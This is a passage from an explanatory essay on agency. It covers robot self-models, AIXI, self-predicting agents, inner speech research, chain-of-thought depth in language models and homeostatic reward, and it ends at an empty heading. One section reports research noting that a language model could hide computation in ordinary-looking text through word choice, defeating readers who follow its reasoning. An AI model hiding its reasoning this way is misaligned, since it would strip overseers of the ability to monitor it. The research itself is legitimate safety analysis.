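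Hu and colleagues also explain why a robot should keep its self-model separate from its model of everything else. A tennis player who takes up badminton has to learn new rules but already knows how to run and hold a racquet. A robot likewise keeps the same body from task to task, so it can reuse what it knows about that body. The advantage is practical. A single model of body and task could predict equally well, but the robot would need more experience because it would have to relearn more of the model for each new job.

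Random movement is risky for a damaged robot. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) avoids this by having the robot walk with its old gait while a motion sensor records how it moves. A program then compares the recording with simulations of likely damage to work out which leg segments are missing or no longer function.

A robot may also need a self-model to interpret what it touches. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft wrist that estimates the force on it from how its flexible actuators deform. If someone cuts an actuator, the same force produces a different deformation, so the estimate is wrong. The paper lists 54 kinds of damage to an actuator, and up to three can occur together, which gives more than 26,000 combinations. The wrist makes a separate prediction for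 each of a few typical kinds of damage, then finds the weighted mixture that best fits a few seconds of data, without identifying the exact combination. This reduced the error in its force predictions by 90%, and the wrist adapted to cuts, burns and glued repairs in under a minute.

None of these robots needs a concept of "me". *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a humanoid that can pick out its own body from several just by sending a command and seeing which one moves accordingly. It then models that body and uses the model to reach for things and avoid obstacles.

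### A man who lost the feeling of his body

In 1971 Ian Waterman, a nineteen-year-old butcher known in the medical literature as IW, lost his sense of touch and of limb position below the neck when an illness destroyed the large nerve fibres that carry those signals. The nerves to his muscles still worked, and he could still feel pain, heat and cold. At first he could move his limbs but couldn't control where they went, and he didn't know where an arm was unless he was looking at it.

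He relearned movement by sight, looking at a limb, deciding what it should do, and correcting it as he watched. He could sit up after a couple of months, but standing and walking took him more than a year. He eventually held jobs, drove a car and lived independently. Jonathan Cole, a neurophysiologist who worked with him for many years, described the effort in his book *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991). IW has to plan and watch movements that other people make without thinking. If the lights go out while he is standing, he falls. Even a head cold can disrupt his concentration enough to keep him in bed.

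In control terms, IW lost most of his state estimate for his own body and rebuilt it using sight. He regained much of his ability to act, even though the feeling of his limbs never came back. This is strong evidence that a person needs information about where their limbs are, but doesn't need to get it by feeling them from the inside. The source still matters in practice, because sight is slower than the lost nerve signals, can't follow every limb at once and uses attention he could have spent on something else.

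IW's case doesn't show that someone could learn to move without ever having had a bodily sense, because he had nineteen years of normal movement behind him and kept his sense of balance and the feeling in his head and neck. It also can't show that something could pursue goals without any experience, because seeing an arm is an experience too. The robots that model their bodies from camera images are better evidence on that point, if one accepts that they feel nothing.

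### Knowing what one can do

A damaged robot can also recover without finding out what is broken. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) presents a method for doing this in less than two minutes. Before deployment, a computer builds a map that predicts how well thousands of behaviours will perform. If the robot is later damaged, it tries a behaviour that the map predicts will work well, measures the result, and uses it to choose the next one. Similarly, an injured animal tries different ways of limping until one hurts less.

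The method is good evidence that recovery doesn't require a diagnosis. But the map is a self-model too, of the robot's abilities instead of its body parts. It also comes from knowledge of the intact body, and Avtges and colleagues point out that methods like this often rely on the damaged robot still behaving somewhat like the simulation. They add that adjusting only the robot's behaviour can work very well for a well-defined task, but can't work out the force on a soft wrist.

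Each test of a behaviour on a real robot leaves the robot in a new position, perhaps already moving or leaning, which affects the next test. A gait that looks good during a short test may also not keep working, so *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) measures the gait that the robot finally selects in a separate three-second run.

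Whether an agent needs to know its abilities in advance depends on how much harm it risks by testing them. Suppose a mouse can jump a gap to reach cheese worth 10, or take a detour that gets it there two steps later, when the cheese is worth only 8.1 to it. If a failed jump earns nothing, jumping is better only when it succeeds more than 81% of the time. A mouse that believes it succeeds 95% of the time, but actually succeeds 50% of the time, jumps and averages 5. If it can jump again and again, Q-learning will lower its estimate of the jump's value to 5 without recording whether it fails because its legs are weak or because the gap is wide. If the first fall would kill it, it must judge its chances before jumping. For a gap it has never seen, it has to do this by combining the gap's width with what it knows about its legs.

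### An ideal agent outside its world

A plan with several steps also depends on what the agent will choose later. The Bellman equation assumes that each later choice will be the best available, so an agent that always chooses the best action needs no other model of its future choices.

Suppose the right turn in the mouse's maze now leads to a second fork, with cheese worth 10 on one side and a shock worth −10 on the other. If the mouse reliably takes the cheese, turning right is worth 9, more than the crumb on the left. If the smell of cheese excites it so much that it turns at random, turning right is worth 0 on average, so it should take the crumb. Only the mouse's own behaviour differs between the two cases. People use this kind of self-knowledge when they leave their credit card at home before walking past the shops.

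Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a general agent, assumes that it will always choose well. It doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each gets a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. After every observation, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability of that observation in that environment. If one environment needs 3 bits and another needs 5, the simpler one starts with four times the weight. If the next observation has a probability of 0.1 in the simpler environment and 0.8 in the other, the more complex one then has twice the weight. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected return across all the weighted environments, though no computer could carry out the full calculation.

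Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI is like a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such a player, Alexei, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. The world can alter the parts Emmy is made of, and she may meet copies of herself.

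Now suppose a mushroom in the passage to the second fork makes any agent that eats it choose its next turn at random. Every environment that AIXI considers takes an action as input and returns an observation. None of them contains the process that chooses the action, so none can describe a mushroom that changes this process. AIXI can consider a mushroom that blinds it, changes how its legs respond to its chosen actions, or ends all rewards. But it plans as though it will still choose the best action after eating, so it values the right turn at 9 when the true value is 0.

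AIXI can't learn from the mistake either. Its history now shows that it turned towards the shock and received it, just as it would have predicted. Only observations change the weights, and the unexpected event was its own action. So AIXI can't represent damage to its own decision-making, even though such damage would leave an agent less able to achieve what it wants, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes.

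*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) defines self-awareness technically as having and using a model of oneself that includes aspects of one's own algorithm. AIXI could at best have an approximate model of this kind, because it considers only what programs can generate, and no program can compute AIXI.

### Agents that predict their own choices

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a model of its own behaviour. It considers many policies that it might be following and gives more weight to those that fit its past actions. It searches only one step ahead. For each possible action, it uses its self-model to predict what it would do afterwards, estimates the return that would follow, and chooses the action with the highest estimate.

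Suppose Self-AIXI knows the maze with two forks, without the mushroom, and initially expects to turn at random at the second fork. It therefore values the right turn at 0 and takes the crumb. If it ever reaches the second fork, it takes the cheese because cheese is better than a shock. Suppose this raises its predicted chance of choosing the cheese next time from 1/2 to 2/3. The right turn is now worth 0.9 × (10 × 2/3 − 10 × 1/3) = 3, so it turns right from then on. If it had watched itself choose at random after eating the mushroom, it could also learn to expect that and avoid the mushroom.

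The example also shows a weakness, because an agent that never reaches the second fork never learns that it can be trusted there. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) reports that the original proof of Self-AIXI's long-run optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. It proposes having the agent occasionally choose at random, and proves that with this change the agent comes close to optimal in the long run.

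Self-prediction also poses a logical problem. If a program predicts which way it will turn and then turns the other way, any definite prediction is wrong. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) avoid such contradictions with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. When the program consults the oracle on whether it is more likely to turn left, the oracle answers at random. The program then turns left exactly half the time, so neither answer is false. Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. An ordinary program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but it can't compute how close it is.

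Self-AIXI still models itself separately from the world. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* had already suggested exploring an alternative, which is to predict actions and observations together. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct version, joint AIXI, and find that it can fail even when the environment just repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match its action. In the proof, an adversary picks the actions, so it is not known whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever cause the problem. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to one removes the problem in environments without randomness.

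Orseau and Ring went further, according to Wyeth and Hutter. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a pattern of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. This model captures every way the world could damage an agent, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

### Meeting a copy of oneself

Self-prediction makes the biggest difference when an agent's own choice is evidence about another agent's choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in when it acts, just as it does when it observes something.

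Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own will always defect, because if the other cooperates with probability p, defecting is worth 1 + 4p and cooperating is worth 3p. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

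An agent that knows it faces an exact copy can reason that the copy will choose as it does. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so both cooperate. The match needn't be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting 5 − 4s, so cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, about 71%.

Meulemans and colleagues also argue that an agent needn't be told about the similarity. Their universal agent gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. Describing two copies of a 1,000-bit program takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits, whereas describing two unrelated programs of that length takes 2,000. The agent therefore expects some similarity between itself and others from the start. This is relevant to AI systems because many may run on the same underlying model.

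One objection is that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, and defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, therefore recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the best expected outcome, treating the action itself as evidence about the world. Meulemans and colleagues choose an evidential rule, partly because it allows cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which learn to predict what follows what. An agent could predict its own actions and still plan causally, so the cooperation depends on the decision rule as well as the self-model.

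The evidential rule also requires the agent to be somewhat uncertain about what it will do. If it were certain that it would cooperate, it would give defecting a probability of zero, and so couldn't work out what defecting would be evidence of. Meulemans and colleagues therefore assume that the agent gives every possible history a probability above zero.

Their ideal agent would still be vulnerable to the mushroom. It has a model of its own choices but doesn't use it when planning. Instead, it looks for the best policy from then on and, like AIXI, assumes it will be able to follow that policy. An agent that expects its judgement to fail has to use its self-model when it plans, as Self-AIXI does.

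### The story of who one is

The removal man could carry the wardrobe without thinking about his ten years with the firm, but there is an argument that robust agency needs a unified self. Thinking takes time and energy, and an agent with rivals can't think about everything, so something has to decide what deserves thought and bear the consequences of a mistake. A mind also consists of many competing processes. A stable sense of what is "me" might save them from constant conflict, much as a firm saves its staff from negotiating a new contract for every task. Without it, an agent that keeps learning could lose its direction whenever its circumstances changed.

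This argument identifies real problems, but some agents solve them without a story about themselves. AlphaZero has to decide which chess moves to examine while an opponent tries to beat it. It uses a formula that favours moves that look promising and moves it has examined little. It has no account of who it is beyond the thin self-model in its search.

Honeybees solve the problem of competing processes when a swarm chooses a new home. Scouts inspect possible sites and return to dance for them, dancing longer for better ones. Longer dances bring more scouts to a site, and the swarm leaves once enough scouts have gathered at one site. The swarm usually chooses well, although no bee compares all the sites and, as far as anyone knows, no bee has a model of the whole swarm. But choosing a nest is a narrow task, and the bees' shared interest in the colony removes much of the conflict that a self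 might have to settle.

Human cases bear more directly on general intelligence. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, Kent Cochrane, known as patient K.C., could not recall a single event from his own life. He could still pursue a goal within a game, such as chess or cards, but his ability to plan his own life suffered badly. When psychologists asked what he would be doing the next day, he described his mind as blank. The brain damage may have caused both problems directly, though, rather than the memory loss causing the planning problem, since imagining the future seems to use much of the same brain machinery as remembering the past. K.C. also still knew his name and many facts about himself, so he hadn't lost his life story completely.

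Long projects require an agent to keep track of what it has done and promised. If two copies of a software agent share an account holding £100, and each promises a supplier £60, they can't keep both promises. To avoid this, they need a shared record of what they have committed to spend, but they don't need to agree on which of them is the original.

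## Inner narration

Many people keep track of what they have done and promised by silently talking to themselves. Psychologists call this inner speech, and an influential tradition holds that planning and self-control depend on it.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the tradition its best-known theory in the 1930s. As Alderson-Day and Fernyhough explain in *Inner Speech* (2015), he thought children first solve problems in conversation with an adult, then talk themselves through problems aloud, and finally do so silently. He believed the talk changes form as it becomes silent, whereas the behaviourist John Watson had thought it only gets quieter. People already know what they are thinking about, so their sentences shorten to notes, and a single word such as "interview" can stand for an appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare.

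On this theory, language reshapes an intelligence that the child already has. A baby crawling towards a toy pursues a goal before it has any words, so basic goal pursuit can't depend on inner speech, though plans with many steps might.

Inner speech combines three things that can occur separately: the experience of a voice, the use of language as a code, and the storage of intermediate results. A shopper who silently repeats "eggs, milk, bread" has all three. An abacus stores the intermediate results of a long sum without any words. A song stuck in someone's head is experienced as a voice but doesn't help solve a problem. Language can also be present without a voice. *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* describes a man who often saw words in his mind, as if on a teleprompter, without hearing or saying them.

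### People who report little inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, tested whether people who experience less inner speech do worse on tasks that seem to need it. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think, they recruited 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little. The groups were similar in age and education.

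| Measure | Much inner speech | Little inner speech | Related to inner speech? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words recalled in order, out of 5 | 4.19 | 3.69 | Yes |
| Rhymes with similar spelling, correct | 92.0% | 84.5% | Yes |
| Rhymes with different spelling, correct | 83.8% | 77.8% | Yes |
| Switching between sums without a reminder, correct | 94.6% | 93.2% | No |
| Switching between sums without a reminder, time per sum | 2.68 s | 2.71 s | No |

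In the rhyming task, participants saw two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and judged whether their names rhymed. Those with less inner speech made more mistakes, but their correct judgements were not reliably slower.

The switching task is the closest of these to goal pursuit. Participants had to add 3 to one number, subtract 3 from the next, and so on, remembering for themselves which operation came next. Both groups took about 0.27 seconds longer per sum than when they only added or only subtracted. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points in the group with more inner speech and 4.9 in the other, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The sample was large enough to detect only medium to large effects reliably, so people with less inner speech may still have a small disadvantage.

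In a fourth task, participants said whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People take longer to tell two different dogs apart than to tell a dog from a cat, perhaps because they silently call both pictures "dog". If so, people with less inner speech should slow down less, but they slowed down as much as people with more inner speech.

Among participants who talked aloud during the tasks, the group with less inner speech recalled words and judged rhymes about as well as the other group. This suggests that speech helps with such tasks whether it is silent or aloud, although participants chose for themselves whether to talk. Both tasks are about words and their sounds, so the results provide little evidence about planning a journey or running a business. But the group with less inner speech included two people with a doctorate or a degree in law or medicine, which takes years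 of planned work.

### Whether anyone has no inner speech

Nedergaard and Lupyan coined the term "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025), Lind accepts that their results are an original contribution but objects that neither these nor earlier findings show that anyone lacks inner speech completely. This seems right as a criticism of the evidence, since Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that many people in their low-inner-speech group reported some inner speech.

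Hurlburt (2026), in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, argues that Nedergaard and Lupyan investigated validity but drew conclusions about what people experience. A questionnaire score can be valid, in that it predicts performance on other tests, without faithfully describing anyone's experience. Nedergaard and Lupyan, like Lind, cite findings from Hurlburt's own method, descriptive experience sampling, which aims for a faithful description. A beeper goes off at random moments, the participant notes what was in their mind just before the beep, and an interviewer later goes through the notes with them.

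Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey report in *Toward a phenomenology of inner speaking* (2013) that studies using this method found inner speech at many moments but not all, with large differences between people. At about 22% of sampled moments, people described a definite thought that came in neither words nor images. One participant was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, yet experienced no words or pictures. Critics reply that the long interviews may shape what people report.

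Hurlburt believes that people with no inner speech, or almost none, exist and are probably common, but that it may be impossible in practice to tell none from almost none. For example, if someone has inner speech at 1% of moments, there is a 55% chance that none of 60 random beeps will coincide with it.

A proven case of someone with no inner speech at all would be the best evidence that planning doesn't need it. Rare inner speech is weaker evidence, because someone who reports little of it might still depend on it for the few decisions that matter most. Fernyhough's model makes this a real possibility, because it holds that inner speech is normally condensed and expands into full sentences under stress or when a problem is hard.

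### Blocking inner speech

Experimenters can also interfere with inner speech directly by having people say something irrelevant, such as the days of the week, while they do a task. *Developmental changes in using verbal self-cueing in task-switching situations* (Kray, Gaspard and colleagues, 2013) reviews experiments in which people alternated between two easy tasks, such as saying whether a picture shows a dog or a car and saying what colour it is. People are slower when they have to keep both tasks in mind than when they do one task throughout. Most of the studies found that irrelevant talking increased this slowdown, whereas tapping did not. The extra slowdown therefore came from losing the use of words, not just from having something else to do at the same time.

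Talking hurt performance most when nothing on the screen showed which task came next. If pictures for one task always appear in the upper half of the screen and pictures for the other in the lower half, people have less need to remind themselves which task to do. In these experiments, inner speech stores only what to do next, and a mark on the screen can store that just as well.

Words can also help when experimenters ask people to say them. Kray and colleagues had 89 children aged 8 to 13 say "picture" or "color" before each trial. This reduced how much alternating between the tasks hurt their performance, but only for those who had already practised the tasks in silence. For the others, saying the word was probably one more instruction to remember.

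Inner speech may also affect self-control. *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust* cites an experiment by Tullett and Inzlicht in which people had to respond to some signals and hold back on others. When irrelevant talking blocked their inner speech, they responded impulsively more often.

These results seem to conflict with Nedergaard and Lupyan's finding that participants with little inner speech switched tasks about as well as anyone. One explanation is that people come to rely on one method and struggle when they lose it. A right-handed person writes badly with the right hand tied, even though left-handed people write well without using that hand. Another explanation is that people with little inner speech use the same language processes as everyone else but don't experience them as a voice. Blocking speech in people with little inner speech would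 help to decide between the two, because they are probably using language if their switching gets much worse and something else if it doesn't.

### Reasoning after the loss of language

Aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, affects language itself as well as the inner voice. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues studied people who had had a stroke in the left half of the brain (*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, 2015). In one test, people sorted cards by a hidden rule. The examiner told them only whether each choice was correct or incorrect, and occasionally changed the rule without warning. The 35 people without aphasia completed an average of 4.4 out of six categories, and the 46 with aphasia completed 2.6. All but one of them completed at least one category, so nearly everyone had understood the task.

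Language comprehension predicted people's scores, but spoken fluency did not. Two participants who could repeat speech fairly well but had great trouble understanding it did very badly. This suggests that the meaning of words matters more for such reasoning than silently rehearsing their sounds, but two people are too few to settle the point.

Brain damage complicates the comparison because the people with aphasia had larger injuries, averaging 126 cubic centimetres compared with 35 in the others. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for injury size, but an injury that destroys language may also destroy nearby tissue that reasoning needs.

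They also report that people with aphasia did worse at arranging pictures into a story, which takes reasoning, but not reliably worse at spotting what was missing from a drawing. The contrast is less clear than it sounds, because their average scores were lower on both tasks (35% against 61% on the stories and 49% against 69% on the drawings). More of them also scored in the clearly impaired range on the drawings (19%) than on the stories (14%).

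Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman they call Chelsea, who had no known brain damage. She was born deaf and had no exposure to language until she received hearing aids at 32. She learned many words but very little grammar. She did well at jigsaws and at copying patterns with blocks. On a test of incomplete patterns, she solved every item that required only matching the pattern, but just 20% of those that required working out how the parts were related. She had no schooling before she was 32 either, which may explain some of her difficulty. In daily life she did household chores and looked after her younger siblings, so she could pursue goals that took several steps.

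Other people have kept some kinds of reasoning despite aphasia. Baldo and colleagues cite a person with severe aphasia who could still work out what someone with a false belief would do, and five people with aphasia who could find things by combining spatial landmarks. Baldo and colleagues reply that language may still help with such tasks. That fits both sets of results, but it gives up the claim that language is necessary, since one clear success shows that a person can do without it even if a low average shows that it usually helps. These people had grown up with language, though, so their successes can't show whether someone could learn to reason in these ways without it.

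People who lose language can still have inner speech. In a small pilot study, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia* found that most participants still reported frequent inner speech. The neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor lost hers after a stroke. She described a "dramatic silence" in her head and had trouble thinking problems through, although she could still think in pictures.

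### Search without words

AlphaZero plans its chess moves without language. For each move it considers, it stores how many times its search has tried the move and the average score of the resulting positions. If a move has averaged 0.5 over nine tries and the tenth scores 1, the average rises to 0.55, and the program becomes more likely to examine that move again. Each step uses the results of earlier steps, so the program has a sequence of operations and a place to keep intermediate results.

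Chess suits this kind of planning because its rules specify in advance what counts as a position, a move and a win. A promise to finish a delivery by noon, unless the customer calls, has no such ready-made format. Language can express almost any goal or condition, which may be its main advantage as a code.

Research on chimpanzees gives some support to this idea. Baldo and colleagues report that chimpanzees with language training solve some problems better than those without it, probably because they have learned to use a token for an abstract relation such as "same". The relation is hard to picture, but a plastic token is easy to handle. Having the symbol is apparently what helps, and nothing suggests that the chimpanzees also need to hear a voice.

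### What a language model can do before it writes

Language models let researchers study written intermediate reasoning without assuming that anyone experiences it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network's layers. In the transformer, the standard design, a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token that the next pass reads, so writing lets the model build on its own results.

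In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model has worked out before it writes anything. In one task, models had to say whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. In another, they read a description of links that formed either one large ring or two smaller ones, and had to say whether two points were on the same ring. Models that had to answer immediately did little better than chance.

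Xu and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the final answer from the model's internal states as it reasoned in writing. In the digit task, the predictions' accuracy stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. The model evidently wasn't justifying an answer it already had. Another method might find information that this one missed, but the model also did poorly when it answered immediately, which suggests that it needed the written steps to reach the answer.

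On common-sense questions, by contrast, the internal states contained a hint of the answer almost from the first word, although answers predicted from this hint were less accurate than the model's own immediate answers. On a mixture of tasks, one model could skip written reasoning up to 16% of the time with almost no loss of accuracy. Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning therefore depends on the problem.

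These results are not directly comparable to the whole programming jobs that software agents can now finish. A test that forbids written reasoning measures what the model can work out before it answers. An agent on a long job may make many thousands of passes, and it also keeps notes, runs programs and reads the results, so its success also depends on what it can store and check along the way.

### Opaque serial depth

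*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a network can compute before it must write something down. The method breaks the network's calculation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add two pairs at once and one to add their sums.

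The depth of a network is the length of this chain in the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs, provided that the circuit isn't unreasonably large. The opaque serial depth counts only the part between one readable piece of text and the next. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any working circuit gives an upper bound. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the bound is

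11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17, so the bound is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of a text adds only 20 steps. For the smallest model, the bound at full length is 4,490. Each step is a single piece of arithmetic, so thousands of them may amount to very little reasoning.

Recurrent networks change this limit because they pass an internal state from each token to the next, so a chain of operations can run along the whole text as well as up through the layers. Suppose a network has 64 layers, represents each token with 4,096 numbers and processes a text of 131,072 tokens. Ignoring constant factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formulas give a depth of 64 × (17 + 12), or 1,856, for a transformer and (64 + 131,072) × 12, or about 1.6 million, for a recurrent network.

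Another design feeds the network's final internal state back in as its next input, without turning it into a word. A thousand such steps would multiply the transformer's opaque serial depth of 1,856 by a thousand. If a network can also store internal states in a lasting memory and work on them again later, its depth has no fixed limit.

In principle, a network can reason at length without words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how much computation these designs allow, which doesn't show that the designs reason well. They also note that their measure depends on a judgement about what is readable. If people could reliably translate the silent steps into text, much less of the computation would count as opaque.

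### Which problems need many steps

A task can last a long time without needing much computation. The controller that multiplies the trolley's distance by −0.618 could hold the trolley near a mark for years with only one multiplication per step.

Some problems that look sequential have short parallel solutions. A person checking whether a list of 1,024 digits contains an odd number of sevens would probably count along the list. A circuit could instead mark every seven with a 1, add the marks in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. That is far below the bound of 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model. So when transformers fail at this task without writing, it is probably mainly because they don't learn the parallel method, rather than because they have too few steps. They can learn to count in writing.

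For other problems, no such shortcut seems to exist. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis studied planning problems of the kind the Bellman equation describes, in which an action can have several possible outcomes. Their results imply that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is correct, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve every problem of this kind, even if it performs many operations at once. An agent solving long and varied planning problems like these would therefore need many steps in sequence.

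Sequential steps are needed for a practical reason. A complete table of answers would avoid them but, as with chess, would be too large to build. For a problem that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or more than 10³⁰.

Each step also needs the results of earlier steps, but these can be stored almost anywhere. AlphaZero keeps them as numbers in memory, and a recurrent network keeps them in its internal state. A bricklayer who returns after lunch can see from the half-built wall where the next brick goes. None of this storage requires an inner voice, and only some of it is in a form that anyone could read.

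Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle hide a computation in ordinary-looking text, using the choice of one word over another to store a result unrelated to the sentence's meaning. The text would still store information for the model, but a reader could no longer follow the reasoning.

Readable words have an advantage over private internal states when several agents share a goal. A colleague who takes over a job halfway through can use a note saying "supplier paid, delivery due Friday", but can't use a list of 4,096 numbers without the network that produced it.

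## Hunger and other bodily drives

A bricklayer can see from a half-built wall where the next brick goes, but not when to stop for lunch. He relies on hunger for that. Hunger signals that his energy is running low, makes food a higher priority, and makes him willing to walk to the sandwich shop. These functions are separate. If hunger only signaled low energy, he would notice it and keep working. If it also made food his priority but didn't make him willing to spend effort, he would put food first but eat only what was within reach.

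Anything that runs on stored energy and has to find more of it probably needs some way of doing these jobs. It needs the kind of hunger animals have only if nothing else can do them.

### Reward as a fall in drive

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals act to reduce their drives, where a drive measures how far an internal quantity, such as blood sugar, is from its target. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. In most reinforcement learning, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the designer simply decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin calculate it from the state of the body. The reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

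reward = D(now) − D(next)

Suppose an animal's target is 10 units of energy, and its drive is the square of its distance from that target. The same meal of 3 units is then worth very different amounts:

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The squared distance also makes a hungry animal cautious. At level 4, a guaranteed meal of 3 units gives a reward of 27. A gamble with equal chances of 6 units and nothing offers the same amount of food on average, but its average reward is only 18, because it gives 36 half the time and 0 otherwise.

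One drive can combine several needs. One formula that meets Keramati and Gutkin's conditions raises each distance to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. With a single need, this gives the squared distance again. An animal that is 6 units short of food and has plenty of water gets a reward of 27 from the 3-unit meal, as before. If it is also 6 units short of water, the meal reduces its drive only from 50.9 to 37.1, a reward of 13.8, which is about half as much. Animal experiments show similar competition between needs, and Keramati and Gutkin give the example that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

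### Why maximising this reward keeps the body steady

Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, its starting drive. If γ is less than 1, it can increase its return only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. The policy that collects the most reward therefore also keeps the body closest to its target over time.

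When γ is 1, the second term vanishes and the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one, whatever happens in between. Suppose a mouse at level 4 can either eat 6 units now, or make a long trip that takes it down to level 1 and then eat 9 units. Eating now gives a reward of 36. The trip gives a reward of −45 as the drive climbs from 36 to 81, and the meal at the end gives 81. With γ = 0.9, the trip has a return of −45 + 0.9 × 81 = 27.9, so the mouse should eat now. With γ = 1, both options return 36, so the mouse has no reason to avoid a trip that nearly starves it.

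Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount. But the result depends on defining reward as a change in drive. The trolley controller, whose penalty at every step included x², the squared distance from its target, worked without discounting. With γ = 1, a mouse whose penalty at each step equalled its drive would also avoid the long trip. Their explanation is therefore only as strong as the evidence that brains reward changes in drive instead of penalising its level.

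### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory could not easily explain why animals eat or drink before they are short of anything. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, experimenters gave rats the same cue every day before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves before the injection.

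A reinforcement learner can learn to warm up before its temperature drops, because doing so causes a small deviation from the ideal temperature now but prevents a larger one later, which increases the return. A thermostat that responds only to the present temperature could not do this. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent learned the same anticipatory response.

Rewards based on actual changes in the body would also arrive too late, since digestion takes time. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals instead estimate what food will do to the body, mainly from its taste and smell, and reward themselves according to that estimate. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals could peck a key for water. Those that received it in the mouth learned to peck, but those that received it directly into the stomach didn't, although both routes relieve thirst.

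An animal's estimate of a bodily need can be wrong. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* (Cassano, Barrile and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice fed 40% of their usual diet drank more and more saccharin solution over several days, while mice with unlimited food did not. The hungry mice were acting on their estimate of a need that saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, could not meet.

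Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a bonus for tastiness to the reward. Suppose a cake contains 3 units of energy and has a bonus of 12. An animal already at its target of 10 loses 9 for overshooting and gains 12 for the taste, so eating the cake gives it a net reward of 3. It behaves exactly as though its target were 12. So an agent with a good homeostatic drive can still pursue the wrong thing if something else contributes to its reward.

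### How far the theory reaches

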